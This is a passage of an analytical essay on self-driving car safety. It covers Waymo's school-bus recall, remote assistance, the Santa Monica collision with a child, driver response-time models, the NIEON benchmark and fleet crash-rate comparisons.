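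In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on. Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November.

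The Austin incident happened eight weeks later. The software fix stopped cars from prioritizing getting out of the way, but it couldn't prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will examine what caused them. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes.

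*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. It is also unclear how many of the later incidents involved remote agents. If many did, better recognition software would mean the agents received fewer questions, and better training and a second check would mean they gave fewer wrong answers.

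### How quickly each kind of help can work

The experiments and cases suggest rough limits for each kind of human help. The remote-driving figure comes from the earlier worked example.

| Kind of help | Time the person needs | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who is already watching the road | 1 to 2 s to respond, plus the manoeuvre | Hazards that are visible several seconds ahead |
| Fallback user who is doing something else | 2 to 4 s to respond, plus 5 to 6 s to act calmly | Limits that the car can predict about 10 s ahead |
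| Remote driver who is already watching | About 1.3 s including network delay, plus the manoeuvre | Slow driving over a reliable connection |
| Remote assistant | Several seconds to many minutes, depending on the queue | A car that can stay safe until the answer comes |

Handing control to a person can't save a car that is a second from crashing. The best reply from defenders of handover is that it shouldn't be relied on for that. UN rules already require a level 3 car to handle emergencies itself and to stop if the person doesn't respond, so a slow or sleeping user doesn't lead directly to a crash. On this view, the Xiaomi and Tesla crashes are arguments against poorly supervised level 2 systems, and the purpose of a handover is to avoid an unnecessary stop in a dangerous place.

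An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that stopping in a live motorway lane carries a 2% risk of a serious crash. If the car first asks the person to take over and 1% of people don't respond, the risk from stopping falls to 0.02%. If one takeover in 1,000 goes badly wrong, the total risk is about 0.12%, still far below 2%. In that case, handover is clearly worth having, as long as the automation drives safely while it waits.

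Asking the person to take over first helps less as cars get better at reaching a safe place by themselves. If stopping on the shoulder carries a 0.2% risk of a serious crash, asking first would lower the total risk only to about 0.1%, and would raise it if more than about two takeovers in 1,000 ended in a serious crash.

Remote assistance has a similar defence, because a car can stop or slow down before requesting help. Waymo still seems to find such help useful, since its remedy for cars that drove into freeway construction zones in 2026 included making more remote assistance available, according to a recall filing published by NHTSA. But in November, California ordered Waymo to keep its cars off freeways after further encounters with construction zones. At freeway speed, the car has to recognise the closed lane and slow down before a remote assistant can respond.

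## Whether fast braking makes up for not slowing earlier

When an emergency leaves no time for a person to help, the outcome depends on how fast the machine was already moving and how quickly it responds. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, the company pointed to its car's quick braking, while critics asked why the car was not going slower.

### The Santa Monica collision

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo hitting a 9-year-old girl at about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026. The Waymo was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, and had turned left into the next street. Five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went to its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling at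 17 mph (27 km/h) in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and hit her about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of an adjoining zone with a 15 mph limit. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). That difference matters a great deal to a child, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

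NHTSA (2026) describes a double-parked SUV instead of a queue. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In both accounts, stopped vehicles blocked the view beside a school at drop-off time.

### How much response time explains

Waymo's post gives no response times or braking rates, but the speeds allow an estimate. Suppose the car and the modelled driver both approach at 17 mph, brake at a constant 7 m/s² and reach the girl at the same point, and that the car hits her at exactly 6 mph. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, while slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. The modelled driver therefore starts braking 2.3 m later, which takes 0.3 s at 17 mph. In general, the difference in response time is

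Δt = (v_h² − v_w²)/(2·b·v₀)

where v₀ is the approach speed, v_h and v_w are the impact speeds of the human model and the Waymo, and b is the deceleration. Braking at 9 m/s² gives a difference of 0.23 s, and 5 m/s² gives 0.42 s. A few tenths of a second can therefore explain the whole gap between 14 and 6 mph, although the car may also have braked harder than the modelled driver.

The table shows the estimated effect of a different approach speed, with the braking rate and the distance at which the girl appeared kept fixed. If the modelled driver takes 0.63 s to respond, a figure from the research behind Waymo's model, then the girl appeared 6.1 m ahead of the car and the Waymo took 0.33 s to respond.

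| Approach speed | Result with a 0.33 s response | Result with a 0.63 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.7 m short | Hits her at 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops 1.8 m short | Just stops in time |

At 15 mph, the Waymo would have stopped before reaching her. This result barely depends on the assumed response time or braking rate. At any constant braking rate, a car can stop from √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph in the distance it needs to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A slower car also travels less far before it starts to brake, which raises that limit slightly.

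On these assumptions, the car was about 6 m past the end of the 15 mph zone when the girl appeared. It could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating gently, at about 1 m/s². If so, holding 15 mph for one more second would have prevented the collision. NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether the car kept to the posted limits.

The table also shows that a lower speed can make up for a slower response. A driver who takes 0.63 s to respond but has already slowed to 13 mph avoids the girl, while a car that responds in about half that time at 17 mph hits her.

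### How Waymo models an attentive driver

Waymo's modelled driver uses an approach to response timing that Engström and colleagues developed at the company. They reject a single human reaction time because in traffic it is often unclear when to start measuring. A driver expects the car ahead to brake for a red light and may already be slowing when it does, but if that car brakes on an empty motorway, the driver has to give up the belief that it will keep going.

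The model therefore measures response time from the first surprising evidence. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) explains how a computer can calculate surprise from predictions of what other road users will do. One measure is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of what then happened. An event with a predicted probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9. In a computational version of the model, the driver brakes or steers once accumulated surprise passes a threshold. A lower threshold makes responses faster but causes more overreactions.

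For practical testing, Engström and colleagues use a simpler version. People watching a recording mark two moments: the first surprising evidence, and the point at which the danger should be clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The predicted response time is 0.63 s if the danger is clear at once and about 1.6 s if it takes two seconds to become clear.

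Researchers fitted the response-time formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a large US study that recorded everyday driving. To represent attentive drivers, they left out cases in which the driver looked away or was visibly drowsy. The formula then explained 62% of the variation in average response times across four simulator studies. Its prediction was close for a fast-developing event (0.94 s predicted, 1.04 s observed), but it underestimated the slowest responses (2.36 s predicted, 3.16 s observed).

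All of this evidence concerns drivers behind another vehicle, and Engström and colleagues leave validation on a wider range of conflicts to future work. The 0.63 s figure is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly someone would respond to a running child.

### Collision-avoidance testing

Waymo's NIEON benchmark (non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict) models a driver who is never drunk or sleepy and never looks away. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no real driver performs this consistently. Waymo uses the benchmark to decide whether new software is ready to drive without a person at the wheel.

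1. Engineers collect situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. They draw on crash records, test-track recordings and Waymo's own driving.
2. They concentrate on situations that separate a faster response from a slower one, because a crash that everyone or no one can avoid reveals little.
3. They run the Waymo software and the NIEON model through the same simulations.
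4. They compare the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury, both for each type of conflict and for vehicles and vulnerable road users as a whole. The software must do at least as well as the model in each group.

The test is demanding in some ways. The engineers simulate the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and count whichever works best, although a real driver would have to choose one. They also give the model a faster response when the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist. A collision with a child counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian.

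Kusano and colleagues also do not estimate the risk that a hard stop causes a crash with someone who was not part of the original conflict. They consider it impractical to require the software to beat the model in every variation, so a good group score can include individual failures. If the model hits something in 10 of 100 simulations and the software in 8, the software passes even if the model avoided some of those 8 collisions.

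Waymo (2022) reported that its software consistently matched or outperformed NIEON. A newer version of the paper, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026), uses the same benchmark and presents results for San Francisco and Phoenix.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had to respond with either the Waymo software or the NIEON model. In the 16 cases where a conflict arose, the software avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided 10. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk and the model removed 84%. The difference of two collisions is small, but the software also left a lower injury risk than the model in every case.

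### Fixed response times and drivers who wait

UN Regulation 157 also uses a human-driver model, but with a fixed response time. If that time is 0.75 s, as in the following-distance rule linked to the regulation, the model matches Engström's when the ramp-up time is about 0.26 s. In events that develop faster than this, the fixed-time driver responds later than Engström's attentive driver and is easier for a machine to beat, while in slower events it is harder to beat. A modelled driver with a 0.75 s response would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at about 16 mph, which would have made the Waymo look slightly better still.

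A fixed response time poorly describes how drivers react in head-on conflicts. Muttart (2026), in *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, found that drivers often see the danger and then wait. When an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line more than 2 s before a possible impact, drivers began braking an average of 1.3 s before impact, regardless of how early the vehicle had crossed. When they had less than 2 s, they braked in the last second, and many braked for less than half a second. Waiting may be reasonable, since an oncoming driver who drifts across the line often drifts back.

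Waiting to brake makes the crash more severe if the oncoming driver does not return to their lane. Suppose two cars approach each other at 72 km/h and one crosses the centre line 4 s before the expected impact without slowing. If the driver in the correct lane brakes at 7 m/s² after 0.75 s, that car has stopped before the crash and the closing speed is 72 km/h. If the driver waits until 1.3 s before the expected impact, the closing speed is about 106 km/h. A machine that matched typical human timing here would still brake later than it could, so human behaviour is a useful benchmark but not always a good target.

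### The speed that the benchmark inherits

In the 2022 version of their paper, Scanlon and colleagues distinguish conflict avoidance from collision avoidance. Conflict avoidance means staying out of dangerous situations, for example by keeping a safe distance and allowing for areas hidden from view. Collision avoidance is the urgent braking or steering needed once a conflict has begun. NIEON models only collision avoidance. Until the conflict starts, it copies the automated car's behaviour, including its speed.

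If Waymo applied the model in the same way in Santa Monica, its modelled attentive driver was also passing the school at 17 mph. The comparison shows that the car braked better than a person would have from that speed, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed. Had the car been doing 25 mph, the modelled driver would have been too. In the table above, the Waymo then hits the girl at 21 mph and the modelled driver hits her at 25, so the Waymo still does better, although it hits her much harder than in the actual crash. A developer could therefore make its cars approach hazards faster without losing its advantage over the benchmark.

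In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Philip Koopman argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged.

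The theory behind the benchmark supports Koopman. Engström and colleagues argue that a driver's response depends on what the driver already believes, and that a driver who expects something acts before it happens. They say their current model cannot represent a driver who slows down, or moves a foot to the brake, because of an early warning sign, and they suggest building reference models of such precautions in future.

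Waymo's defenders can reply that the test deliberately separates braking from approach speed. A test of emergency braking has to hold the approach speed constant, or its result would mix two skills without measuring either one. Kusano and colleagues describe collision-avoidance testing as one of several methods, and other tests can examine how the car approaches a school. This is a good defence of the test, but Waymo's post used the result as evidence of the car's "material safety benefit" in the event as a whole.

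Koopman's careful driver is also an ideal, and many people may drive past that school at 17 mph or more. Speed measurements from the same street at drop-off time would show how many. The Waymo was traveling 8 mph below the limit, but it had just turned a corner and may not have reached its intended speed.

The time lost by slowing depends on how often a car does it. Passing a 100 m queue at 13 mph instead of 17 takes 4 s longer. Driving 10 km across a city at 13 mph instead of 25 takes almost 14 minutes longer, so a car cannot treat every row of parked vehicles as if a child were behind it and has to recognise where a child is likely. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relies on numbers someone enters for each place to do this. In Santa Monica the clues were unusually strong, since the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school.

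Another reply is that Waymo's crash record reflects both how early its cars slow down and how quickly they brake. If the cars habitually approached hidden pedestrians too fast, they should injure more of them than they do.

### Crash rates across the fleet

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

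| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo shows its own confidence intervals only on charts. The intervals in the table were calculated with the standard Poisson method for counts of rare events, assuming the human rate is exact. The counts in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

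The human rate for injury crashes is an estimate, because drivers don't report all of them to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of every reported crash of a highly automated vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60 to 75%). Its rate of crashes with known injuries was 81% lower.

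Waymo's collision-avoidance tests don't cover whether hard braking causes crashes from behind, but the study offers some evidence. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. These results give no sign that Waymo's braking makes such crashes more common.

The IIHS data on pedestrians are too sparse to show whether Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate. Waymo had one qualifying crash, and the interval runs from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. The absence of deaths is no more informative, because at the human rate about one fatal crash would be expected in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none.

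Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Almost half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so fewer people were on board to be injured. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says the data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the study has no crash rates for its competitors. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also raised the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

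Despite these limits, two different methods show large reductions, and reporting differences alone seem unlikely to explain them. The fleet record is therefore good evidence against the claim that Waymo's cars are generally reckless around pedestrians. It does not fully answer Koopman, because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careful, sober drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's reduction compared with them is 64% instead of 82%. Waymo says it cannot make this comparison properly because nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

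Neither benchmark represents a careful driver, because NIEON models a driver with perfect attention but no foresight of its own, and the average human driver has some foresight but doesn't always pay attention.

### Why an average cannot settle a single event

A fleet's overall injury rate reveals little about how its cars behave in one kind of situation, such as whether they slow down beside schools. The Santa Monica crash is presumably among Waymo's seven pedestrian injuries. If the car had slowed down and avoided the girl, there would have been six, and the reduction would have risen from 92.5% to 93.5%.

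Self-driving cars can have a good average safety record and still be worse than human drivers in some situations. Suppose about one of the 93 expected pedestrian injuries would happen beside schools at drop-off time. If three of Waymo's seven injuries happened there, its cars would be about three times as dangerous as human drivers in that setting, but the overall reduction would still be 93%. With numbers this small, it could take years to detect such a weakness in the statistics.

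Regulators therefore investigate specific behaviour as well as overall crash rates. In its inquiry into the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA is examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The recall query that Claims Journal reported in November 2026 also concerns one behaviour, how the cars respond to stopped school buses, in a fleet with a low crash rate. Waymo says that its crash statistics cannot establish whether the cars are safe enough, and it relies on a separate safety case for that.

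The relevant comparison is between what the car did and what else it could have done at that moment, as with the cars that stopped in junctions during the blackout. In Santa Monica, slowing to 13 mph along the queue would have delayed the car by a few seconds and, on the assumptions above, would have prevented the collision even if the car had responded only as quickly as a human.
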